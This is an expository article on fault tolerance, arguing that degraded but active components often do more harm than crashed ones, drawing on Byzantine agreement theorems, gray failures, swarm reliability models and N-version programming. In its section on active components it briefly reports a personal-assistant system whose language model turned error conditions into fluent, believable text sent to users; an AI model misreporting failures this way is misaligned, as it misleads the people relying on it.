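# Why degraded but still active components can be more dangerous than failed ones

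## What it means for a component to fail only partly

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working after some of its parts have gone wrong. Engineers usually achieve it through redundancy, supplying more components than the task needs so that the system can lose a few. A component can be a robot in a group, a server in a data centre, a sensor on an aircraft, or an AI agent that passes its results to other agents. Brasileiro recounts in *Constructing Fail-Controlled Nodes for Distributed Systems* (1995) that the relays and vacuum tubes of the 1940s failed so often that fault tolerance was an overwhelming concern for the designers of the first computers.

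A degraded component no longer meets its specification but still acts on other components or sends them output. For example, a sensor can drift, a server can answer a thousand times too slowly, and an agent can pass on a plausible but wrong figure. A crashed component has stopped completely and sends nothing. Redundancy is simplest in that case, because the other components detect that it has stopped and take over its work. Engineers in several fields have reported that a system that easily survives a crashed component may be disabled by a degraded one, although a partly working component is sometimes more useful than none.

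### Kinds of failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a standard vocabulary. A fault is a cause, such as a software bug or a worn-out chip. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure happens when a component's service departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure, because a program overwrites the bad value before anything reads it. When a component does fail, the system around it may still work correctly, depending on its design and above all on its redundancy.

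Failures can be ranked by how much they limit what the faulty component can do. A crash is the most limited kind, because the component works correctly up to some moment and does nothing afterwards. Lost messages come next, where the component keeps running but some requests or replies go missing. The third kind is lateness. Hardware is fail-slow if it still works correctly but far below its normal speed. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collected examples from large computer clusters. Vibration cut one disk's throughput a thousandfold, to 100 kilobytes a second, and a loose connection slowed memory cards to a quarter of their normal speed. Fourth, a component can deliver wrong values on time and in the right format. The last kind, the Byzantine fault, puts no limit on behaviour. The component may even send conflicting information to different members of the system,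 so that they cannot agree on what it reported or on whether it is faulty.

Each kind of failure roughly includes the ones before it. A crash amounts to losing every message from some moment on, and a lost message is one that arrives infinitely late. A design that tolerates arbitrary behaviour therefore tolerates everything milder, but it needs more copies. Kopetz (2004) puts the number at 3k + 1 for k faulty members, compared with k + 1 if faulty members reliably fall silent. The kinds are ordered by how freely a faulty component can behave rather than by how much damage it does, so a slow component may stop a whole cluster while one with a Byzantine fault may do no harm.

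### Fail-stop, fail-silent and "silent failure"

Much of the theory of fault tolerance assumes that components stop cleanly when they fail. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) gives the classic definition of a fail-stop processor. Such a processor halts before any erroneous change of state becomes visible to other processors, and any other processor can detect that it has halted. A reserved part of its storage survives the failure, so the others can read it and resume the interrupted task.

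A fail-silent component gives either correct output or no output. This guarantee is weaker than one that also requires the component to announce its failure. Other components may have to infer from a long silence that it has halted. Schneider points out that if the processors' clocks disagree, two processors may differ over whether a third has halted, with disastrous results if it has not.

Schneider judges that most real processors are not even good approximations of fail-stop ones, and Brasileiro reports that off-the-shelf processors fail in arbitrary ways often enough to rule them out for a growing number of applications. Engineers have to build in fail-stop behavior, using self-checking circuits or several processors that run the same computation and compare results. Self-checks take time to catch a fault, and bad output can escape before they do. A design's coverage is the share of a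 component's faults that take the form its engineers assumed. The remaining faults reach other components, which were not built to handle them.

Authors use the word "silent" in opposite senses. For Avižienis and colleagues, a silent failure is one in which the component delivers nothing at all. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) apply "fail-silent" to a server that has halted without its clients knowing. In recent work on language-model agents (language models that take actions through software tools), a silent failure is one that raises no alarm, and the component is typically still producing output. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) defines the term this way. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages that such agents exchange, counts 20.7% of 8,335 failures as silent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026)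 tests agents against "silent corruption", in which a tool call succeeds but returns wrong data, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. A fail-silent component is designed so that it cannot return wrong data. A plainer name for a failure without an alarm is an unnoticed failure. Avižienis and colleagues call it "unsignaled" and treat it separately from what the component does wrong, which is sensible because a crash can go unnoticed too.

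### Present and faulty, or gone

Determining whether a degraded component is worse than a failed one requires measuring the group's performance with the degraded component in place and again with it removed. If the group does better without it, the component is doing net harm.

Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, turned this removal comparison into a number for robot swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate without a central controller. Let P_o be the performance of N healthy robots, P_F the performance when m of the N are faulty but still present, and P_S the performance of a healthy swarm of N − m. Their measure of fault tolerance is

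FT = %ΔP_F − %ΔP_S = (P_F − P_o)/P_o − (P_S − P_o)/P_o

The baseline cancels, which leaves FT = (P_F − P_S)/P_o. This value is positive when the faulty robots still help the swarm more than they hinder it, and negative when the swarm would be better off without them.

In a simulated warehouse, 25 robots search for requested items and carry them to a delivery area. The robots have no map. A robot in the delivery area broadcasts that it is there, its neighbours pass the message on, and a robot with the right item follows the most recent signal. The table shows how many items the robots delivered in 500 seconds. With no faults, they delivered 39.

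| Robots affected | Taken away | Always signal that they are in the delivery area | Cannot pick up items | Cannot communicate | Cannot deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 12 |

A swarm with three robots that could not deliver items delivered only 12 in total, compared with 36 for a swarm without those robots, an FT of −0.62. The swarm must deliver items in the order they are requested, so a robot that holds the next item and cannot hand it over blocks all the others. With three robots that could not communicate, the total was 40 against 36, an FT of +0.10, so on these figures they were worth keeping. Such small differences are unreliable, though. Removing three robots gave a slightly better result than removing two, which suggests that totals vary by a few items from run to run. That variation is far too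 small to explain the fall to 12.

The robots that always signalled from the wrong place did almost no damage. This is surprising because they fed their neighbours false information, which sounds worse than failing to deliver.

Milner and colleagues also define robustness, which compares the share of performance the swarm loses with the share of its robots that are faulty. A swarm can count as robust and still do better without its faulty robots. With three falsely signalling robots, the swarm lost 10% of its performance and 12% of its healthy members, so it met the definition, yet the 22 healthy robots alone did marginally better. Only comparing the swarm with and without its faulty robots shows whether the group should remove them.

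The comparison has limits. An absent component is not quite the same as a crashed one. A dead server is nearly equivalent to an absent one, but a dead robot still stands in the way. Removing a component can also help when nothing is faulty. In a separate test of swarm size, 100 healthy robots delivered 74 items and 150 delivered 69. In a swarm that crowded, a healthy robot could fail the comparison, so the result for the full healthy group must be considered alongside the other two.

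### How an active component does more harm than a missing one

One way a faulty component causes harm is through the decisions of the healthy members, which keep using what it sends or reacting to where it is. A stalled robot, for example, can anchor the working robots around it. Schneider describes a similar problem in computing, where a malfunctioning processor exposes wrong information and healthy processors act on it. They do their work correctly but get the wrong result. A missing component would give them nothing to act on. Among language-model agents, bad input can be hard to recognise. *When Messages Go Wrong* describes a message that arrives without its evidence fields but in a valid format, so the next agent carries on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which the language model turned error conditions into fluent, believable text and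 sent it to the user.

A faulty component can also tie up resources that other components need. Gunawi and colleagues report that a network card in one machine of a 100-machine cluster slowed from a gigabit to a kilobit per second. Tasks that had to communicate with that machine could not finish. While they waited, they kept their slots on healthy machines, which left no free slots for new jobs and slowed the entire cluster. If the card had failed completely, those tasks would presumably have hit an error and released their slots. The warehouse robots that could not deliver did their damage in the same way, but they held the next place in a queue.

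Finally, a partly failed component can look healthy enough that nobody replaces it. Spare machines help only if something detects that they are needed, and many systems detect failure with a simple probe, such as a regular "heartbeat" message. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, uses the term "gray failure" for cases where a component passes its health checks while its users have problems. The blog post *Gray Failures* (2020), on The Paper Trail, gives the example of a service that passes probes run inside the data centre, although an overwhelmed firewall has been shutting out its users for the last hour.

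In one of the Azure cases, a storage server was running out of free space, but the manager software still classified it as healthy and sent it new data. The server crashed, rebooted, was classified as healthy again, and received more data. After several rounds, the manager stopped using it and had the remaining servers make fresh copies of its data, which left more of them short of space. Each crash was easy to detect, but the damage came from the periods between crashes, when the server was running and eligible for work.

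These routes often run together. A slow machine holds resources for as long as it does because it still passes for a working one.

### Three thermometers

Three thermometers stand in a room at 20 degrees, and a controller averages their readings. If one dies and the controller leaves it out, the average is still 20. A degraded thermometer that sticks at 80 is much worse than a dead one, because the average becomes (20 + 20 + 80)/3 = 40 and the controller turns on the cooling in a room that does not need it.

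If the controller instead takes the median, the middle of the three readings, it still gets 20 even though the faulty thermometer reads 80. Changing the rule for combining the readings removes the extra harm, although the room and the fault are the same.

Other rules give different results. If the controller averages the readings but records a dead thermometer as zero, the average drops to about 13, because nothing marks the zero as a crash. If the controller waits for all three readings before it acts, a very slow thermometer holds up the whole system, even though every number it sends is right. The median also fails if two thermometers stick at 80, because the median is then 80. A crash weakens the median's protection too. If one thermometer dies and another then sticks at 80, the two survivors read 20 and 80, and no rule can identify the right reading from those two numbers alone.

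So whether a degraded component is worse than a missing one depends on what the rest of the system does with its output.

### How bad and how often

How much harm a fault does is separate from how often it occurs. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the two when they define a dependable system as one whose failures are neither more frequent nor more severe than its users can accept. The total harm from a kind of fault is roughly its rate times the harm per occurrence. If a server crashes a hundred times for every time it runs slow, and a slow spell does fifty times as much harm as a crash, crashes still do twice as much harm overall.

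Gunawi and colleagues describe fail-slow hardware as "rare but deadly". They say it does so much harm partly because it is less common than outright failure, so engineers have not built their software to expect it. In their 101 reports, diagnosis took months in 17% of cases and minutes in only 1%, with the time unknown for 45%. The reports are good evidence that slow hardware can do great harm, but they can't show how common it is, because engineers contributed incidents they remembered for their severity, and an institution that saw the same cause many times reported it only once.

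Huang and colleagues state that gray failure was behind most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure. Azure's redundancy absorbs many ordinary crashes every day before they become incidents, so this too is not a claim about how often gray failure occurs.

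## What agreement theorems say about crashed and misbehaving members

In the agreement problem, the healthy members of a group must all settle on the same value even though some of the others are faulty. For example, when several database machines handle one payment, either all of them must record it or all of them must discard it. Computer scientists have proved how many members a group needs to survive f faulty ones. The number is usually higher when the faulty members misbehave than when they crash, and it also depends on who counts the votes, whether messages are signed, and whether the members know how long a message can take. The well-known counts of f + 1, 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 apply under different combinations of these conditions.

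### Copies behind a trusted voter

The setting that needs the fewest copies has several copies of one program and a voter that never fails. The copies receive the same requests in the same order, known time limits keep them in step, and the voter combines their outputs. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) shows how many copies are needed to survive f faults. If a faulty copy can only stop, f + 1 are enough, because every output that arrives is correct and one copy is still running after f failures. If a faulty copy can produce wrong output, the group needs 2f + 1, so that f + 1 correct answers outvote f wrong ones. Surviving two faults therefore takes three copies in the first case and five in the second. The controller that took the median of three thermometers was a voter of this kind, with f = 1. The same count applies to a vote among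 language-model agents, but it doesn't limit how many of them go wrong together.

Voting works only if the healthy processors start from the same input, and *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains why this is hard to arrange. Each reading comes from one device, such as a radar, and a faulty device can send different readings to different processors. Wiring all the processors to the same line does not help, since a weak signal may register as a 0 at some of them and a 1 at others. Even a healthy clock can give two processors different times if they read it just as it advances. The processors therefore have to compare what they received and cannot leave this to a trusted voter.

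### One traitor among three generals

Lamport and colleagues turned this into a story about generals who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to the lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can lie about what someone else said. But every message sent arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and a general can tell when an expected message was not sent.

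If one of three generals is a traitor, no method can guarantee agreement. Suppose the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. The commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Despite the conflicting report, Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because a loyal commander ordered it.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and both lieutenants are loyal. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully reports that order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, and so must attack. But the commander has told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. For all Lieutenant 2 knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so Lieutenant 2 must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. Further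 rounds of messages would not help as long as the traitor's lies stay consistent.

Without the traitor, the two loyal generals could easily agree. A crashed general does little harm. If the commander dies before sending anything, both lieutenants notice the silence and follow a default order, such as "retreat". If the commander dies after reaching only Lieutenant 1, Lieutenant 1 passes the order on, and Lieutenant 2 can trust the report because generals who can only crash never lie. The group would clearly be better off without a two-faced member, meaning one that sends different things to different members, but the loyal generals cannot exclude the traitor because neither knows which of the other two to ignore.

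Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions received. If the commander is loyal and sends "attack" but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor, Lieutenant 2 receives "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 1, and so attacks whatever Lieutenant 3 says. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, all three relay their orders truthfully. Each then has two "attack" orders and one "retreat", so all three attack. A traitorous commander can still choose what the lieutenants do but can no longer make them act differently from one another.

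A group needs at least 3f + 1 generals to survive f traitors. The proof builds on the result that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f imaginary ones. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, which the method can handle, so the three could cope with a traitor, contradicting the earlier result. The group needs just as many generals even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. The number of messages the algorithm takes also grows quickly, from 9 for four generals to 156 for seven, because the generals must relay reports of reports.

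### Groups with several kinds of fault

It is wasteful to plan for f traitors if most faulty members simply crash. Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, therefore counted three kinds of faulty member separately. Let a be the number of two-faced members, s the number that send everyone the same wrong value, and b the number that have visibly crashed. If the members relay each value for m rounds after the original sending, the group needs

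n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m ≥ a

members in total. Each two-faced member adds two to the requirement directly and a third through the extra round of relaying. With m as small as it can be, the condition becomes n > 3a + 2s + b.

The formula was correct, but the algorithm behind it was flawed, despite having a proof. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, found the flaw while checking the proof by computer. Their smallest counterexample has a crashed sender and four receivers. Three receivers are healthy, and the fourth is two-faced, sending a different value to each of the others. Each healthy receiver records an error and reports it to the others. Every receiver then discards all errors before taking the majority, which leaves only the values from the two-faced receiver, so the healthy receivers disagree. Adding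 healthy receivers doesn't help, because the algorithm discards their accurate reports of the sender's crash as if they had crashed themselves.

Lincoln and Rushby repaired the algorithm by giving a reported error a different mark from an error that a receiver observes directly. They admit that they had earlier written convincing proofs of other versions that were also wrong. The computer-checked version satisfies the original bound, which allows a group of seven to withstand any one of these combinations:

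| Rounds of relaying (m) | Two-faced (a) | Consistently wrong (s) | Crashed (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A two-faced member uses up as much of the margin as three crashed ones. However, engineers have to choose m in advance, and protecting against two-faced members weakens the protection against consistently wrong ones. A group of seven that always relays twice is guaranteed to tolerate only two consistently wrong members, while one that never relays is guaranteed to tolerate three. If nothing else goes wrong, the group survives six crashes with either setting.

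In this bound, a member counts as crashed only if every healthy member can see the failure. A member that dies halfway through sending its value leaves some receivers with a good value and others with nothing. Lincoln and Rushby count it as two-faced, along with a member whose messages arrive late at only some receivers. An ordinary crash at a bad moment can therefore count as much in the bound as sending conflicting values to different members. A broken link between two healthy members counts slightly less, since engineers can treat the receiver as consistently wrong and not count the sender as faulty.

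### Signed messages

The traitorous lieutenant succeeded by misreporting the commander's order, which unforgeable signatures prevent. Lamport and colleagues show that, with such signatures, three generals can cope with one traitor. If a loyal commander signs only "attack", a traitorous lieutenant cannot produce a signed "retreat" order, so the loyal lieutenant sees only "attack". If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange orders, see that the commander signed both, and apply the same rule for that case, such as retreating. With enough rounds of messages, the method works against any number of traitors.

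That result covers a single commander who issues an order. The limit is stricter if every member starts with its own value and the healthy members must keep any value they all share. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which collects the known limits in one theorem, gives the limit for this case as fewer than half of the members being Byzantine, assuming messages are signed. If half the members were faulty, they could behave exactly like healthy members that had started with the opposite value. Every signature would be valid, and the messages would not reveal which half was healthy.

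### When a slow member looks like a dead one

All of these methods rely on noticing when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on how long messages can take. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) removes that limit but assumes that no member lies and that every message eventually arrives. Even then, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if one member may stop without warning, because the others cannot tell whether a silent member is dead or very slow. They may wait forever for it, or go ahead and later find that it was alive and had decided differently.

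The proof first shows that some starting position must leave both outcomes open. If every starting position fixed the outcome, two positions that differed in only one member's input would lead to opposite decisions. But that member might be the one that had stopped, and the others then couldn't tell the two positions apart, so they would decide the same way in both. The rest of the proof shows that, from any open position, there is a way to deliver the oldest waiting message that still leaves both outcomes open. An unlucky series of delays can therefore postpone the decision forever, even though every message is eventually delivered.

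The impossibility arises because members might die during the process. Fischer and colleagues also give a procedure that always reaches a decision, with no time limits, provided that a majority of members are alive at the start and none dies before it finishes. The live members do not need to know beforehand which members are dead. The impossibility result also allows for randomised methods that reach a decision with probability 1, so it does not rule out agreement in practice.

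Real networks usually fall between the two extremes. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied networks with a time limit that is either unknown or holds only after some unknown moment. Agreement then requires 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes and 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults.

These counts follow from how many answers a member can safely wait for. If f members may have crashed, a member must be able to act after n − f answers, because no more may arrive. Two members may receive answers from different sets of n − f, and if those sets don't overlap, the two can reach opposite decisions. Any two such sets share at least n − 2f members, so n must be greater than 2f. If the f faulty members are Byzantine, they could all belong to both sets and send the two members conflicting answers. The sets then need at least f + 1 members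 in common so that at least one of them is not faulty. This means n − 2f must be greater than f, which gives n > 3f.

Without a reliable time limit on message delivery, signatures do not reduce the number of members needed for agreement. They expose a member that sends conflicting messages once the others compare what they received, but two healthy members may have to decide before they can compare messages. *Granular Synchrony* (2024) shows that if enough of the links have time limits, even if not all do, a group can reach agreement despite crashes in half its members or Byzantine faults in a third of them.

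Unreliable timing therefore narrows the gap between crashed and misbehaving members. *Hydrozoan* (Yu, Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) describes an agreement protocol for blockchains that needs at least 3f + 2c + 1 members to withstand f Byzantine members and c crashed ones. Each crash requires two extra members, compared with one when every healthy member can detect it, while each Byzantine fault still requires three. If the only faults are crashes, seven members can withstand three of them in this setting, compared with six when time limits are known.

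A slow but otherwise correct member is hard to classify. If engineers set a time limit and treat anyone who misses it as faulty, a limit that is too short can make every healthy member count as faulty. Yu and colleagues' protocol avoids this by deciding in two rounds of messages when at most p members are faulty or slow, and in three rounds otherwise. A member that answers too late has the same effect on the two-round decision as one that never answers.

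They also tested small groups spread over six regions, with one member in distant Tokyo. After one nearby member crashed, protocols that decide in two rounds took 216 to 223 milliseconds, and after a second crash, 402 to 409. The member in Tokyo was no slower than before, but the crashes had removed the spare members, so the group could no longer decide without its answer.

### Trusted hardware

Some designs give each member a small protected device that prevents the member from sending conflicting versions of a message to different recipients. *Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) describes a device that signs every outgoing message and gives it a number that the device never reuses. Receivers accept only one message for each number. A faulty member can still send nonsense or stay silent, but it cannot send one message numbered 12 to one member and a different message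 numbered 12 to another. A group then needs only 2f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, the same as for crashes. *uBFT* (2022) adds that a member must also be able to pass on proof of who sent a message, as digital signatures allow, a condition that goes back to *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* by Clement, Junqueira and colleagues.

The saving holds only if the protected device never misbehaves, although it may crash. With 2f + 1 members, two sets of f + 1 may have only one member in common, and *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) notes that this member may be Byzantine. Agreement then depends on the device forcing that member to send both sets the same thing. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, point out that researchers regularly find security holes in such devices, and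 one hole can expose every machine of the same type. A crash also causes problems because the device loses its state. Before the member can rejoin, the others must agree on which messages it had already sent, and Leinweber and Hartenstein find that this agreement cannot be guaranteed without time limits.

Researchers also disagree about whether the smaller groups perform better. Critics have argued that designs with 2f + 1 members lose responsiveness, safety and the ability to work in parallel. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) replies that these designs use resources more efficiently than those with 3f + 1 members, except in rare cases.

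The table gives the smallest group that can withstand f faulty members of one kind in each setting.

| Setting | Crashed | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted voter, known time limits | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| No trusted voter, known time limits, unsigned messages | f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| No trusted voter, known time limits, signed orders from one commander | f + 1 | f + 2 |
| No trusted voter, unreliable time limits, with or without signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
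| No trusted voter, unreliable time limits, signatures and trusted hardware | 2f + 1 | 2f + 1 |

The entry of f + 2 for signed orders is simply the smallest group in which two loyal generals remain who could disagree.

### What a worst-case count leaves out

Byzantine faults include crashes by definition, so no theorem of this kind could show that crashes are harder to tolerate. The useful result is the size of the difference, which ranges from none with trusted hardware to a factor of about three with unsigned messages and known time limits.

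The member counts in these theorems are based on the worst possible behaviour. The proof for three generals shows that some pattern of false messages from one will always make the other two disagree, but nothing steers a broken sensor toward that pattern. If it sends both of the other members the same wrong reading, they will agree, although they may both do the wrong thing. The theorems treat every disagreement as equally bad and don't estimate the average harm.

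Agreement theorems also do not give the odds of staying within f faults. Schneider notes that the number of faults a design tolerates is unrelated to how reliable its components are. Frank and colleagues illustrate this with Raft, a widely used protocol that tolerates crashes but not Byzantine faults. Three machines that each fail with a probability of 1% keep the system working correctly 99.97% of the time. Nine machines that each fail with a probability of 8% achieve the same figure, even though the larger group tolerates four crashes and the smaller one only one. Both calculations assume that machines fail independently, but real machines often do not, because a bad software update can hit many of them at once.

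Byzantine faults seem to be much rarer than crashes. Frank and colleagues cite a rate of about 0.01% at Google for processors that compute wrong results, compared with 4% a year for ordinary server faults. If both are yearly rates, ordinary faults are 400 times as common. Many of the wrong results may also be easier to tolerate, since a processor that miscalculates once and sends everyone the result gives all members the same wrong answer rather than conflicting ones.

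Evidence from Sui, a public blockchain, supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues report that software bugs have halted the network five times, while nobody has publicly recorded a member sending conflicting messages in more than 1,200 operating periods of about a day each. Some cases may have gone unrecorded, and Sui's members have money at stake, an incentive to behave that doesn't apply to a faulty sensor.

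## When adding more copies lowers reliability

Adding a copy can raise the number of faults a group withstands, but it also adds another component that can go wrong. Whether reliability rises or falls depends on how a failed copy affects the others and whether copies tend to fail together.

### The textbook formula

Suppose a system has N copies of a component, each copy fails with probability p, and the system works as long as at least one copy does. Its reliability, meaning the probability that it works, is

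R = 1 − p^N

With p = 0.1, one copy gives 0.9, two give 0.99 and three give 0.999. On this formula another copy always helps.

The formula multiplies the copies' failure probabilities together, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. It also assumes that a failed copy doesn't affect how well the others work. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines a robot swarm in which a partly failed robot can hinder the rest. The robots stay together by radio and travel as a group toward a beacon. If a robot loses all power, it drops out of the radio network and the others drive around it. If its motors fail while its radio still works, it remains part of the group and can hold the others in place. Winfield and Nembrini therefore judged total failure of a robot to be the least serious fault for the swarm.

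### A model with three states

To capture this difference, Winfield and Nembrini put each robot in one of three states. It works, it has the harmful partial failure (probability p1), or it has failed completely (probability p6, because complete failure is the sixth fault on their list). The swarm fails if even one robot has the harmful fault, or if every robot is dead. The probability that no robot has the harmful fault is (1 − p1)^N. That figure still includes the case in which all N robots are dead, which has probability p6^N, so subtracting it gives

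R = (1 − p1)^N − p6^N

The table uses their example, in which p1 = 0.001 and p6 = 0.1.

| Robots (N) | No robot has the harmful fault | All robots are dead | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 0.1 | 0.8990 |
| 2 | 0.9980 | 0.01 | 0.9880 |
| 3 | 0.9970 | 0.001 | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 0.9960 | 0.0001 | 0.9959 |
| 10 | 0.9900 | almost 0 | 0.9900 |
| 100 | 0.9048 | almost 0 | 0.9048 |

Reliability peaks between three and four robots. The third robot cuts the chance that all are dead by 0.009 and adds about 0.001 to the chance of a harmful fault. The fourth cuts the chance that all are dead by only 0.0009 and adds about 0.001 to the chance of a harmful fault. Every robot after that lowers reliability, and a swarm of 100 is barely more reliable than a single robot.

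Making the harmful fault rarer improves reliability far more than adjusting the size of the swarm. If p1 were a hundred times smaller, the best size would rise only from 3 to 5, but a swarm of 100 would be 99.9% reliable.

Winfield and Nembrini attach "a clear health warning" to this result. They concede that an optimum of three or four robots may look meaningless, since a swarm needs more than that to do its job. The model counts a swarm as working even if only one robot works. They suggest combining the three states with a minimum number of working robots. Reliability then still peaks, but at a larger swarm size. With the same failure rates, a swarm that needs at least ten working robots is most reliable with 16 robots, at about 0.984, and reliability falls to about 0.90 with 100.

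A more doubtful assumption is that one stalled robot stops a swarm of any size. Winfield and Nembrini had already seen signs in simulations that the moving robots can sometimes pull the stalled one along. If a hundred robots can do this, or leave it behind after a delay, the model greatly exaggerates the danger. A later swarm-size model uses measured recovery times instead. The three-state formula is therefore a poor guide to how many robots to build. But it does show that where a single harmful failure is fatal to the group, extra copies soon add little protection and keep adding risk.

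### Assumption coverage

The same formula follows from an argument about computers that Powell first published in 1992. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) defines assumption coverage as the probability that an assumption about a system holds in reality. Engineers therefore cannot guarantee reliability higher than the coverage of the assumptions behind their design.

Let q be the probability that a unit fails and s the share of failures that are active and fatal to the group. The coverage of the crash assumption, for a single failure, is then 1 − s. Putting p1 = sq and p6 = (1 − s)q into the three-state formula gives

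R = (1 − sq)^N − ((1 − s)q)^N

If a unit fails with probability 0.01 and one failure in ten is active, a group of two fails with probability of about 0.0021 and a group of three with about 0.0030. Adding a second copy greatly improves reliability, but adding a third cancels part of that improvement. A group of ten fails about as often as a single unit.

If each unit fails with probability q and a share s of those failures are active, a third copy lowers the chance that every unit has crashed by roughly q² and raises the chance of an active failure by roughly sq. It is therefore worth adding only if s is smaller than q. Better components make this condition harder to meet, because when units rarely fail, two copies are already very unlikely to both crash, and a third has little left to prevent.

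Powell considers a ten-hour mission with units that last five years on average. A single unit fails in about 230 missions per million. If 99% of failures are crashes, a pair fails in about 4.6 missions per million and a group of three in about 6.8. Adding the third unit improves reliability only if fewer than one failure in about 4,400 leaves a unit active.

Engineers can instead assume that a faulty unit may do anything, which raises the coverage to 100%. Powell's design then needs four units to survive one fault, in line with the 3f + 1 count from the agreement theorems. Any two failures among the four make this design fail, which happens in about 0.31 missions per million, roughly one-fifteenth the rate for the pair at 99% coverage. The pair is better when more than about 99.94% of failures are crashes, because it has fewer units that can fail. Powell concludes that a more permissive assumption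 has higher coverage but does not necessarily make the system more dependable. Methods that make faulty units fall silent aim to raise the coverage of the crash assumption without adding so many units.

Duplication can also create a danger that no single unit has. Essamé, Arlat and Powell showed that a pair of fail-safe units can become less safe if its members hold inconsistent information, even though each satisfies the safety rules by itself. Suppose two copies of a signalling computer each admit only one train to a stretch of track. If requests reach them in different orders, one copy may admit train A and the other train B. Neither has broken the rule, but acting on both decisions puts two trains on the same track.

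### Five agents and a vote

When components vote, one harmful member does not always make the whole system fail. If five language-model agents answer a question and each is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If two of the five are degraded, the result depends on how those two behave, as the table shows for a yes-or-no question.

| The two degraded agents | Majority is right |
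|---|---|
| Stay silent, and the voter ignores them | 97.2% |
| Guess at random | 91.8% |
| Both back the wrong answer | 72.9% |

If the two degraded agents are silent, at least two of the three healthy agents must be right, which happens with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. If the two back the same wrong answer, one mistake by a healthy agent gives that answer a majority, so all three healthy agents must be right, with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Removing the two degraded agents would therefore raise the group's reliability from 0.729 to 0.972. With them, the group of five is less reliable than one healthy agent working alone, which is right with probability 0.9.

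Adding healthy agents would fix this. A group with two agents that always back the wrong answer needs seven healthy members to get back above 97%. But in the three-state model, no number of healthy robots makes up for one that has stalled.

An agent's silence helps only if the voting rule adjusts to the number of agents that answer. A rule that always requires three matching votes needs all three healthy agents to be right, so it produces a correct decision only 72.9% of the time. Most of the remaining cases end without a decision, which is usually safer than a wrong one.

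When voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger odd-sized group is more accurate. The case for adding voters therefore depends on their errors being independent, which researchers have tested first with computer programs and then with language models.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct programs outvote the faulty one.

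The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently dates from 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on the same million inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together far more often than chance would explain. Based on each program's failure rate, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number of inputs on which two or more programs should fail at 127 if failures are independent. The actual number was 1,255.

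Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They paired 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. If the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on 115 of the inputs, but this happened on 429.

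Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents had this fault. Among the 21 imperfect programs, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

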